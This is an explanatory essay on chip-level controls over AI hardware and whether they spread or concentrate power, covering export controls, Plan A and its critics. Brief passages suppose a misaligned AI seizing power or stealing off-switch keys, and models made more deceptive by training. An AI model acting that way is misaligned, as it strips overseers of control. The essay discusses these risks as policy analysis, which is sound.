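# Do Chip-Level Controls on AI Concentrate Power or Spread It?

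## Chip-level controls and the meaning of power concentration

Chip-level controls are mechanisms in or attached to AI chips that let someone other than the user check, limit or stop the chips' use. AI chips here are high-performance processors made for data centres, where thousands of them work together to train and run AI models. The term excludes chips in phones and games consoles. The mildest controls report roughly where a chip is, and the most drastic would shut it down.

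Interest in chip-level controls grew largely out of export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the rules proved hard to enforce. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A reliable location check would have exposed the move to China. Researchers also thought rival states could use such hardware more broadly, to check that each was keeping to an agreed limit on AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed Plan A, a verified US-China agreement. Critics reply that anyone who can stop a treaty-breaker's chips can also stop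 other people's.

### Why chips are the governable part of AI

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and processing power, or compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and send across a border, but compute comes from physical machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this makes compute easier to govern. Large-scale training uses so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects. Regulators can measure computing power, and only a few firms make the chips. Rules could also target AI chips without affecting those in laptops and cars. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less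 than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

The supply chain is narrow at almost every stage. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, Newtalk, 2026).

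Those shares include phone processors and many other chips, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips, where TSMC's share is probably larger. TSMC also makes the AI chips that Google designs. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), even Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, relied on TSMC for the core of its AI chips until the US government tightened its controls.

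AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and three firms dominate its supply. SK Hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

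Most of these companies are in the United States or allied countries, so a few governments acting together could put a mechanism into nearly every leading chip. This makes the idea practical, but it also alarms its critics.

The opportunity to introduce chip-level controls may not last. Revenue at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, grew 20% in a single quarter of 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites an estimate that the more ambitious ones would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari writes that this is on the same order as how long chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for the plan to work. Chips that China designs and makes for itself would carry such a mechanism only if China agreed to it.

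Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, around a quarter of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of their compute from such companies.

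Chips are easier to count than algorithms, but nobody has an exact tally. Most sellers do not publish unit sales, so You and colleagues estimate them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Their best estimate for Huawei's 2025 output is about 800,000 AI chips. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, perhaps because it covered only chips made entirely within China. Smuggling makes the count less certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 chips smuggled there in 2024, but doubts that the total reaches the millions needed to close much of the gap with American companies. These estimates are good enough to show who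 has most of the compute, but not to find every hidden cluster.

### The mechanisms, and which of them exist

*Location verification* is a check that a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, which is enough to show that it is not in, say, China.

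Nvidia already sells something close to this. Its Fleet Intelligence software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the US Commerce Department uses the records in audits. The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the software compulsory for cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, by the company's count. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock equal to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 100,000 H100s would be half a percent of that. Congress is considering a bill that would require tracking by law, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report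 Says* (2026).

*Remote attestation* gives an outsider cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running. The manufacturer fixes a secret key inside the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a record of its firmware and settings, and the outsider compares that record with a list of approved values.

Attestation is also on the market. Nvidia offers it on its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and Intel runs a service that can attest Nvidia chips individually or several working together. Cloud customers use attestation to check that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. A treaty inspector would want much more, such as proof of how much compute a training run used, from an owner with strong reasons to cheat and a laboratory where it could take the chip apart. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warned that makers of commercial versions had not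 typically designed them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

*Limits on how many chips may be linked* would work because the largest models have needed thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed. The chip would allow fast connections only within an approved group and slow down all other traffic. Ansari describes a proposal to hold outside traffic below one gigabyte per second. No chip on sale has such a limit. The idea may be becoming less useful, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, on machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

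An *operating licence* is a signed, temporary permission that a chip needs to avoid stopping or slowing down. It can expire on a set date or after a set amount of computation. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold processor features under a similar scheme called Intel On Demand. Ansari judges that hardware-enforced licences for AI chips still need research and development.

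An *off-switch* lets an outside party stop chips from working, either by command or by withholding permission. A licence that the issuer can refuse to renew is therefore already a slow off-switch. Ansari says purpose-built off-switches are also at the research stage. Nvidia has said that its fleet software is not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

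These mechanisms can work together. A chip that combines a location check with a licence could stop working when it leaves an approved country. O'Gara and colleagues describe deactivating smuggled chips this way as a benefit, since it might let companies keep selling to countries that Washington would otherwise cut off. Today's products mostly report information and don't stop chips from working, but the next generation of chips could use the same information to shut down.

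The technology also doesn't determine whom it serves. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, allows only legitimate software, which helps deter theft. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip was sold as a security device but contained a back door that let officials read private data. The Center for a New American Security cites the first as a good example of hardware controls and the second as a bad one. One big difference between them is who holds the keys, and therefore who can issue commands or permissions.

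### What counts as power concentration

Power concentration here means a lasting shift of control over AI, and through it over society, to very few people, one company, one state or an AI system. Google has a quarter of the world's compute, but rivals or regulators could still reverse that commercial lead, so it would count as power concentration only if it became impossible to undo.

A company might gain control by owning the systems that do most of the economy's work. O'Gara and colleagues point to mass automation that leaves individuals dependent on corporations and governments, because people whose labour nobody needs have little bargaining power. Chip-level controls could help such a company if it held the keys or could persuade the keyholder to slow its competitors.

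A government might use AI against its own citizens or against other states. Surveillance that once required many informers takes far fewer people with AI, which O'Gara and colleagues see as a way to strengthen autocratic regimes. A small group of officials within the government who have authority over the chips could also gain power that the legislature and the courts never meant to give them.

Power could also concentrate in the AI itself. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and people call it rogue once it acts outside their control. An AI might take power deliberately, or people might hand it power gradually, since a firm or an army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide. An off-switch might let people stop a rogue system, but an AI that stole the keys could use the switch to stop everything else.

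Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, list the centralisation of power among the risks of doing so. Supporters and critics of chip-level controls can therefore agree that the danger is real. They disagree about how large it is compared with the danger the controls are meant to reduce.

### Why the answer has to be net

Whether chip-level controls concentrate power on balance depends on how the risk with them compares to the risk without them. The risk with them includes capture, which means someone takes over a control by law, force, theft or collusion and uses it for purposes it was not built to serve. The argument that the controls are open to abuse and the argument that an unchecked race is dangerous each cover a different half of this comparison.

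A little arithmetic makes the structure plain. Let *b* be the chance of lasting power concentration without the controls. Let *r* be the chance with the controls in place and uncaptured, and *c* the chance that somebody captures them and gains lasting power that way. The total risk with the controls is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*, and the controls reduce the risk only if

*c* < (*b* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

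Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls would cut the risk from 20% to 10% if nobody captured them. On this measure, they would be worth having as long as the chance of capture stayed below about 11%. If they did nothing about the other routes to concentration, so that *r* equalled *b*, any chance of capture would make them not worth having. This calculation treats every concentration of power as equally bad, which few people believe. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is far worse than an overly powerful government will accept a higher *c* to avoid a rogue AI.

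Power over AI would be unevenly spread even without chip-level controls. Five companies own most of the compute, and Ansari notes that cloud providers routinely suspend customers, so anyone who rents compute can already be cut off, though by cruder means. Export controls would also continue and might widen. Chip-level controls add a risk of capture that begins when the hardware ships, even if no one has used them yet. *Secure, Governable Chips* counts it as an advantage that governments could have the features installed and leave them idle until needed, but a later government could use the same features for different purposes.

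Supporters hold that chip-level controls spread power, because rivals who can check each other's compliance can agree on limits and need not race to dominate. Opponents hold that the controls concentrate power, because whoever can halt most of the world's AI chips can control AI, even if the mechanism was built for another purpose. The value of *c* depends mostly on disputed questions about what the mechanism can do, who controls it and whether governments would keep the safeguards. How far *b* exceeds *r* depends mostly on how dangerous misaligned AI is and what the alternatives would bring.

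## The case that chip-level controls spread power

The US and Chinese governments can't see what is running in each other's data centres. If one slowed its AI companies for safety, it would have to trust that the other had done the same, and neither is likely to. Supporters of chip-level controls think this is a large part of why the two countries are racing, and that the race would leave one country, or a few people in it, far ahead of everyone else.

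### From racing to verified limits

A race in AI tends towards a single winner because AI can speed up AI research. A company whose AI is good at research builds a better AI sooner, and the new AI does even better research. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that if this cycle runs fast enough, the countries behind may find it practically impossible to catch up.

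When AI systems do AI research, more chips make progress faster. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that an AI-driven surge in AI research would go about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with a likely range of 3.5 to eight times. A country with many more chips than its rivals could therefore stay ahead for months or years longer.

The leading country would also have a motive to use that time against its competitors. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says that it could destroy them, and that they would eventually catch up if it didn't. He expects a similar struggle inside the winning country, where a president and a chief executive might fight over who commands the AI. Rivals who foresee all this have a reason to attack first.

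Verified limits are supposed to change what each side stands to gain. Aarne and Petrie treat the choice as a bet, and a simplified version shows how it works. Say a state values the present balance of power at 1 and victory in the race at *V*, and gets nothing from defeat or catastrophe. If it breaks an agreement first, catastrophe follows with probability *q*. If there is no catastrophe, the state wins with probability *p*. It does better to keep the agreement if

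(1 − *q*) × *p* × *V* < 1.

Suppose a state values victory at one and a half times the present balance of power, and whoever breaks out first has a 75% chance of winning. The state should then keep the agreement if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie's fuller model gives a threshold of about 10% for the same values.

Chip-level controls lower *p*, the chance that a state wins if it breaks out first. If inspectors catch a cheat within days, the other side can start racing again at once, and the cheat gains very little. If breaking out first gave a state only an even chance of winning, it would be worth 0.75 even with no risk of catastrophe, and a purely selfish government would stay in the agreement. Without checks, a year's secret head start might push *p* close to 1.

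The argument therefore doesn't depend on either government fearing misaligned AI, though that fear would help. Kokotajlo thinks that, for reasons of power alone, everyone should want a deal except the handful of people who might expect to end up in charge.

The result is sensitive to *V*, however. A government that valued victory at three times the present balance, and gave itself a 90% chance of winning, would keep the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 63%. Nobody knows what values Chinese or American leaders would assign to these quantities, and the leaders may not know themselves. Aarne and Petrie call their model simplistic, but expect its general conclusion to hold in a more realistic one.

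### How Plan A would work

The most detailed attempt to turn this argument into a policy is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper, would arrive in 2030 without intervention. The United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

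*Tracing the chips.* The two governments first tell the few companies that design and make new chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send auditors to the factories. Then they look for the chips already in use. Most of these are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments trace many of the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario.

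That figure looks ambitious given how many chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time. To find 98.5% of the world's AI compute, investigators would have had to find more than half of the smuggled chips, even if they found every other chip.

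In the scenario, the world has roughly ten times as much compute by 2029, so the chips smuggled so far would be a much smaller share of the total, though smuggling may also have grown. Kokotajlo worries that Beijing itself may not know where all its chips are, in which case it could not prove its good faith. Adding location verification to chips now would make a later search easier, and the AI Futures Project recommends chip tracking as one of its early steps.

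*Audited data centres.* Next, both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, which Plan A calls "whitesites". Each country sends auditors to the other's sites to install monitoring equipment and make sure nobody interferes with it. The chip-level control is therefore largely a device attached to the chips and guarded by inspectors, and does not depend on special circuits inside every chip.

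This equipment isn't ready yet, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it is one to two years away. 80,000 Hours reports that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Before Plan A came out, the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) had similarly found that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse each other's records without exposing the secrets in them.

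Someone could still run a secret project on the 1.5% of chips that the search misses. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, because it would have so little compute. Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, says that members of the team had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain. If a secret project could move much faster than they think, a verified agreement might let the most successful cheater gain a decisive advantage.

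After an initial pause, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek resume training more capable AI, but only up to a shared ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, and the companies sell access to their systems around the world. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

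If one country had many more AI systems than another, it would soon pull ahead even if the systems were equally capable. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be nine times what it was at the start. Plan A therefore limits growth as well, to about one doubling a year, through tradable permits for compute. Part of the proceeds goes to citizens as a dividend, so that people who lose their jobs to AI keep some economic power.

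Companies would have to publish their models' architecture, training methods and safety techniques. They would not have to publish the models themselves, and data centres that serve customers would remain private. A firm that was behind could then copy the leader's methods without rediscovering or stealing them.

Kokotajlo also sees publication as a check on people who already have power. If researchers found that Claude, Anthropic's AI, was biased in Anthropic's favour, outsiders could look at the training and judge whether somebody had put it there on purpose. They could also look for a secret instruction to obey a president during a constitutional crisis. Independent auditors could do some of this, but the public would have to trust that nobody had bribed or pressured them.

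A requirement to publish may also reduce the incentive to make discoveries, since competitors can use them too. The AI Futures Project at first expected this to slow algorithmic progress. But according to a reader's comment on the project's announcement, a co-author of the plan later conceded on a podcast that researchers like publishing and that most of the slowing would have to come from regulators.

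*Shares for countries that join.* Other countries join over the first year or two, accepting the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth the systems produce. However, Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls their inclusion a nice gesture, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Kokotajlo expects consultation from the start, but admits that the scenario is vague about how much power each country ends up with.

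A last element, mutually assured compute destruction, would let each rival disable or destroy the other's new AI compute if the agreement failed.

### What the plan forecasts for 2035

In the scenario, about ten firms across three to six countries each have at least a quarter of the leading firm's compute by 2035. That would be a big change from today, when no Chinese firm would qualify. A quarter of the compute held by Google, the current leader, is about 6% of the world's AI compute, which is more than all Chinese companies own together.

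A firm with a quarter of the leader's compute would not keep up on compute alone. If Larsen's estimate also holds for smaller gaps, the firm would take about three times as long as the leader to get through an AI-driven surge in research. The firms in the forecast stay close because the leader has to wait at the ceiling and the others can read its research. If the ceiling failed, or companies learned to publish papers that left out the important parts, the field could shrink from ten firms to one or two fairly quickly.

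The forecast also assumes that the United States gives up its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. He says the country would keep its lead in compute, and the deal might even lock that lead in. American companies would dislike sharing their methods, which they regard as some of their most valuable property, but Kokotajlo thinks governments could force them to publish. The forecast puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%.

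Kokotajlo claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the alternatives the group examined, and above all less than if the race continued. He doesn't claim that it would be less concentrated than it is today. He makes a partial exception for a complete halt to AI development, which he regards as a serious rival to Plan A. The power-based case for chip-level controls therefore depends on a forecast of how badly an unchecked race would go. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly, with several companies always close to the front, will see much less for the controls to prevent.

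### Guarantees that states could give each other

Plan A is one of many possible agreements. Aarne and Petrie consider what states could promise each other if AI chips came with flexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant processor that checks or enforces agreed rules. They divide these promises into balance-of-power guarantees, which stop any state from getting too far ahead, and sovereignty guarantees, under which a state may get ahead but shows that it will not use its lead to threaten others.

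They describe seven ways to guarantee a balance of power, which states could combine.

| What states would agree to | Would it need flexHEG? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the inputs to training, such as model size, data or total computation | Yes, to check or enforce the cap | Better algorithms get more out of the same inputs |
| Cap the total compute in data centres | No, tracking the chip supply is enough | Algorithms still improve |
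| Cap what models can do, as measured by tests | Yes | Developers may cheat on the tests, and a state with more chips can still run more copies |
| Share access to the leading models | Partly: chips could refuse to run a model until its developer had shared it | Automatic sharing probably needs a trusted go-between |
| Give each bloc a veto over development or deployment | Yes, in the simplest form through operating licences | A veto on particular training runs is much harder to build than one on whole chips |
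| Do all frontier development in one international project | Only to check that nobody is working outside it | Governments would have to accept a very large political change |
| Limit the size of armed forces | No | AI might give an advantage in hacking, strategy or persuasion without any new weapons |

Two of the seven don't need flexHEG. Counting and tracking ordinary chips might therefore provide some of the power-spreading benefits that supporters claim for advanced ones, with less new machinery for anyone to misuse. But a cap on chips still lets states compete on algorithms, and a state with a better algorithm can get more from the same number of chips.

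The veto is the clearest example of how an off-switch could spread power. In its simplest form, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding an operating licence. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to do this often, but the threat would give a country that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Without a veto, that country's leverage shrinks each year as the leader gets further ahead. The arrangement works only if no bloc can escape the others' veto while keeping its own, which depends on who controls the keys.

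Sovereignty guarantees require less of the leader. The leader might promise not to develop anything that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, such as very advanced missile defence, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. FlexHEG processors in military drones might one day prove that the drones would reject orders to attack. Aarne and Petrie count this among the most speculative ideas in their report.

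Checking such promises would be hard. An unforeseen invention could make a nuclear deterrent useless, so inspectors might have to watch a country's entire research system. By the time of such an invention, the countries behind would also be much poorer and weaker relative to the leader and have little left to offer in a bargain. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to much prefer sovereignty guarantees, while states that are behind may push for a balance of power before it is too late.

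Only balance-of-power guarantees support the claim that chip-level controls spread power. A sovereignty guarantee might prevent a war, but a country could honor one and still come to dominate the world economy.

Aarne and Petrie also think an agreement would usually be more stable if states only checked each other's compliance than if the chips themselves blocked forbidden work, provided the checks were reliable. With checks alone, a state that detects cheating can abandon the limits immediately. Automatic blocking would keep states from simply leaving, but a state that secretly learned to break the locks could refuse to approve any change to the rules and would then be the only one free of them. Checks alone would also give governments less new power over chips, because they can't stop anyone from using the chips.

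### The argument that verification permits wider exports

Chip-level controls might also spread AI without any treaty. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple argue this in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A government that worries about misuse now has to choose between letting powerful AI spread with little oversight and restricting who gets it. Restriction leaves the advantage with countries and companies that already have the chips. If a buyer could prove what it was and wasn't doing with its chips, the seller would have less reason to refuse the sale.

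Some proponents of chip-level controls compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers held back because only sellers knew how worn a car was. Once sellers could prove the mileage, more people were willing to trade. AI developers similarly can't prove how they trained a model or what safeguards they added without giving outsiders full access to the model.

Ammann and Dalrymple propose a processor beside the AI chip, inside a casing that wipes any stored secrets and disables the chip if somebody tries to open it. The processor could confirm that a model had passed a safety test, or how much compute its training had used, without revealing anything else. An American company could sell chips abroad together with models that run only on those chips, and have some confidence that customers could not copy the models or remove their safeguards. Ammann and Dalrymple estimate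 that a three-year research programme costing about $30 million could develop the technology far enough for industry to finish it.

Part of this seems plausible. Some export restrictions exist because officials can't tell where chips go or what people do with them, and better information would weaken that reason. O'Gara and colleagues make a related argument about deactivating smuggled chips. But the US government also restricts exports to keep China behind, and proof that a Chinese laboratory was using its chips peacefully would not satisfy officials who want it to have fewer. The hardware makes wider exports easier to defend, but politicians would still have to allow them.

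Access to chips is also different from control over them. A country that imports chips with conditions attached can use more AI than a country that has none, but it depends on whoever sets the conditions. A hospital or small company may be happy to accept this, but a government that wants to be independent of the United States could see the same chip as a means of controlling it. Ammann and Dalrymple want engineers to develop the design in the open, so that outside experts can look for back doors. That would help buyers trust that the mechanism works as advertised, but they would also need to know who could change its rules later.

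### Whether China would see a need for a deal

All of the larger agreements need China, and China may not want one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, makes this objection to Plan A, a scenario in which China signs because it can see that it is losing. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A rising power with that record may not believe it needs "one of the most invasive deals in world history" to save itself.

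The critic says the American lead may shrink. Even if it doesn't, AI may not advance fast enough for an eight-month lead to be decisive. And even if such a lead would be decisive, China's leaders may not realise it in time.

Kokotajlo, replying under the essay, accepts that the argument for China's interest in a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see the danger of being a few months behind. But he says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally does. The critic accepted this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that Chinese leaders probably don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously now and think time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal while they believe both.

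His reply shows that one side will usually want a deal, but the other side has to agree to it. Somebody has to persuade the United States to give up a race it expects to win if China is behind and frightened, or persuade China if it is catching up. Plan A deals with this partly through a trade in which the United States shares its algorithms with China in return for a guaranteed lead in compute. It also relies on the leading country fearing something besides defeat, such as misaligned AI, a war or a dictatorship at home. Those fears may come late. In many of the roughly 100 war games the AI Futures Project has run, the United States and China agreed to an emergency shutdown, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

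Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably already made cooperation less likely, mainly because they led to smuggling, and nobody can account for the smuggled chips.

He has also changed his mind about the order of events. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the two countries reach a deal. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo called this a possible regret and said that serious rules at home would make a deal with China more likely. He was encouraged by a letter from about 1,000 employees of AI companies, published after Plan A, which said that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. A government wouldn't need chip-level controls to slow development at home, because it can send inspectors to its own companies, but coordinating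 with other governments would require checking foreign data centres, either with hardware or with a great many inspectors.

### How the parties would settle disputes

If China does sign, each government will be able to see what the other is doing, and sooner or later one of them will dislike what it sees. The same critical essay argues that Plan A barely addresses what happens then.

In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. The economic value could be huge, but regulators rely on testing models before release, and those tests mean less if a model can gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general,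 countries in the scenario ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its "bargaining clout".

The critic replies that agreements exist partly to replace this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is meant to produce different results than a test of strength would. Under Plan A, each country would give its greatest rival the means to cripple its economy, so it would reasonably want to know beforehand how the two would settle a dispute. The critic suspects that Plan A lacks a procedure for this because any that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. With only two members, nobody could break a tie, and neither is likely to give a third country the deciding vote.

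Kokotajlo answers that the group debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He also argues that published research and mutual deterrence, even with governments improvising case by case, would be a big improvement on the present, when governments have neither. The critic responds that vagueness makes the plan harder to adopt. Leaders would be accepting a definite new danger, a rival with power over their economy, to avoid one that is uncertain and hard to picture.

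In his reply, Kokotajlo defends the plan's value better than he explains how countries would come to sign it. Two governments are probably less dangerous when they argue with good information than when they race without it. But firms and countries stay level because of the ceiling, and somebody has to decide every few months what it allows.

A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion describes how this might go wrong without a dramatic confrontation. In the reader's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. Its model seems slightly smarter, though the usual tests don't show it. An overworked American agency starts asking questions, but companies in Europe and the United States copy the method before the agency makes progress. Months later there are signs that the method makes models more deceptive, but the president is busy with other crises. The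 reader doubts that regulators could slow progress more than twofold this way, and expects companies and countries that bend the rules to come out ahead. They would rather restrict chips and chipmaking machines, which governments can find and count. Larsen also says that a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting compute is worth developing, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

Other critics think the plan centralizes too much authority. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers the charge that a "cadre of elites" would ration compute and decide which research to permit. The AI Futures Project denies that the deal creates a global planner. American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban only the most dangerous lines of research, and each country would keep regulating its own companies.

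This defence makes the other objection harder to answer. With no central authority, nobody can overrule the United States and China, and a decision weighted by bargaining strength will mostly be theirs. Under Plan A, other countries would have AI systems, data centres and income that they might never get from a race, and their experts could read the research and object in public. Kokotajlo thinks concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, is far less bad than a single global dictator. That is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race that one person might win, but most countries would still have very little control over the technology's limits.

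## The case that chip-level controls create a master switch

Critics of chip-level controls warn of a master switch that would let one party, or a few, turn off most of the world's AI chips. Whoever held it could use it against a company or country they merely disliked. Some of these critics want governments to regulate AI, and some support milder rules on chips, but all of them object to anyone having the power to halt AI on a large scale.

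### From strict controls to permanent power

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes this case. Its author is an expert on AI computation who was a leading adviser to the US government on chip export controls. The author argues that the harm done by slowing AI down depends on how governments do it. The essay replies to people who see only two options: carry on at the present speed and probably risk extinction, or slow down, which they think would do almost no harm because the benefits of AI would only arrive a little later.

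AI chips are general-purpose machines, so the same chip can train a dangerous model or run a shop's customer service. According to this argument, so many people have legitimate uses for chips that nobody could control them as tightly as some people propose without intruding heavily on everyone's privacy and freedom.

The next step is that whoever ran such a regime would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and compute is so important. Supporters' own forecasts strengthen this step. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, as the AI Futures Project expects, stopping the chips would stop much of the economy. Someone who thinks AI will never matter that much has little reason to fear a master switch or to build one.

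Chip-level controls also become more dangerous as they become more effective. Plan A aims to find nearly all of the world's AI chips so that nobody can run a large secret project on the rest. A control that missed a third of the chips would leave plenty for a cheat to use, but a dissident or a small country could use them too.

The author also argues that democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken the institutions that limit them, makes it more likely that somebody would use the regime to lock in their own power. The author considers it especially dangerous to set up such a regime while backsliding is rapid.

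Finally, the abuse might be permanent, and the resulting society "could plausibly be worse than no future at all". The essay doesn't explain why such a government could never fall. One possible reason is that dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A ruler who replaced them with AI, and could switch off everyone else's AI, would be much harder to overthrow.

This last step depends on which countries are outside the system. If the United States alone held the switch, other countries would have a strong reason to make their own chips, and American power over them would shrink as they succeeded. Sastry and colleagues expect restrictions on China to have this effect over time, though they think an independent supply chain would be very hard to build. A switch held jointly by every country able to make advanced chips could last longer, because no country outside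 the group would be able to build an alternative. The international agreement that makes controls effective could therefore also make their abuse harder to escape.

How much added risk of permanent tyranny is acceptable depends on how bad it would be compared with an AI catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that strict controls cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If the two are equally bad, the controls are worth having as long as they raise the chance of tyranny by less than ten points. If tyranny is twice as bad, the limit is five points.

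The author gives no estimates, but thinks the controls would probably add much more risk than they remove. The essay compares this to Russian roulette, where people who think they are removing bullets may be adding them. It makes a good case that the controls trade one risk for another, but gives much less support for the claim that the added risk is larger. The author accepts some export controls, and rules that make sellers check who their customers are, but argues that the danger grows as controls become stricter.

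### Why uranium is an imperfect precedent

Supporters often reply that governments already control uranium without tyranny, a comparison Sastry and colleagues develop at length. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into a concentrate, and enrichment plants turn the concentrate into reactor fuel or, with more work, bomb material. Similarly, chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive, and inspectors can watch them.

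Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because a single company dominates some steps in chipmaking, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear supplier countries restrict has between six and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues also point out that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and think the nuclear controls are probably part of the reason.

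They list several weaknesses in their own comparison with nuclear controls. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them as they can uranium. Nuclear controls took decades to develop, often after crises, and didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb. A finished AI model is also easy to copy, and running it takes much less compute than training it, so one leak can undo years of control over chips. A stolen bomb design is less useful because the thief still needs uranium.

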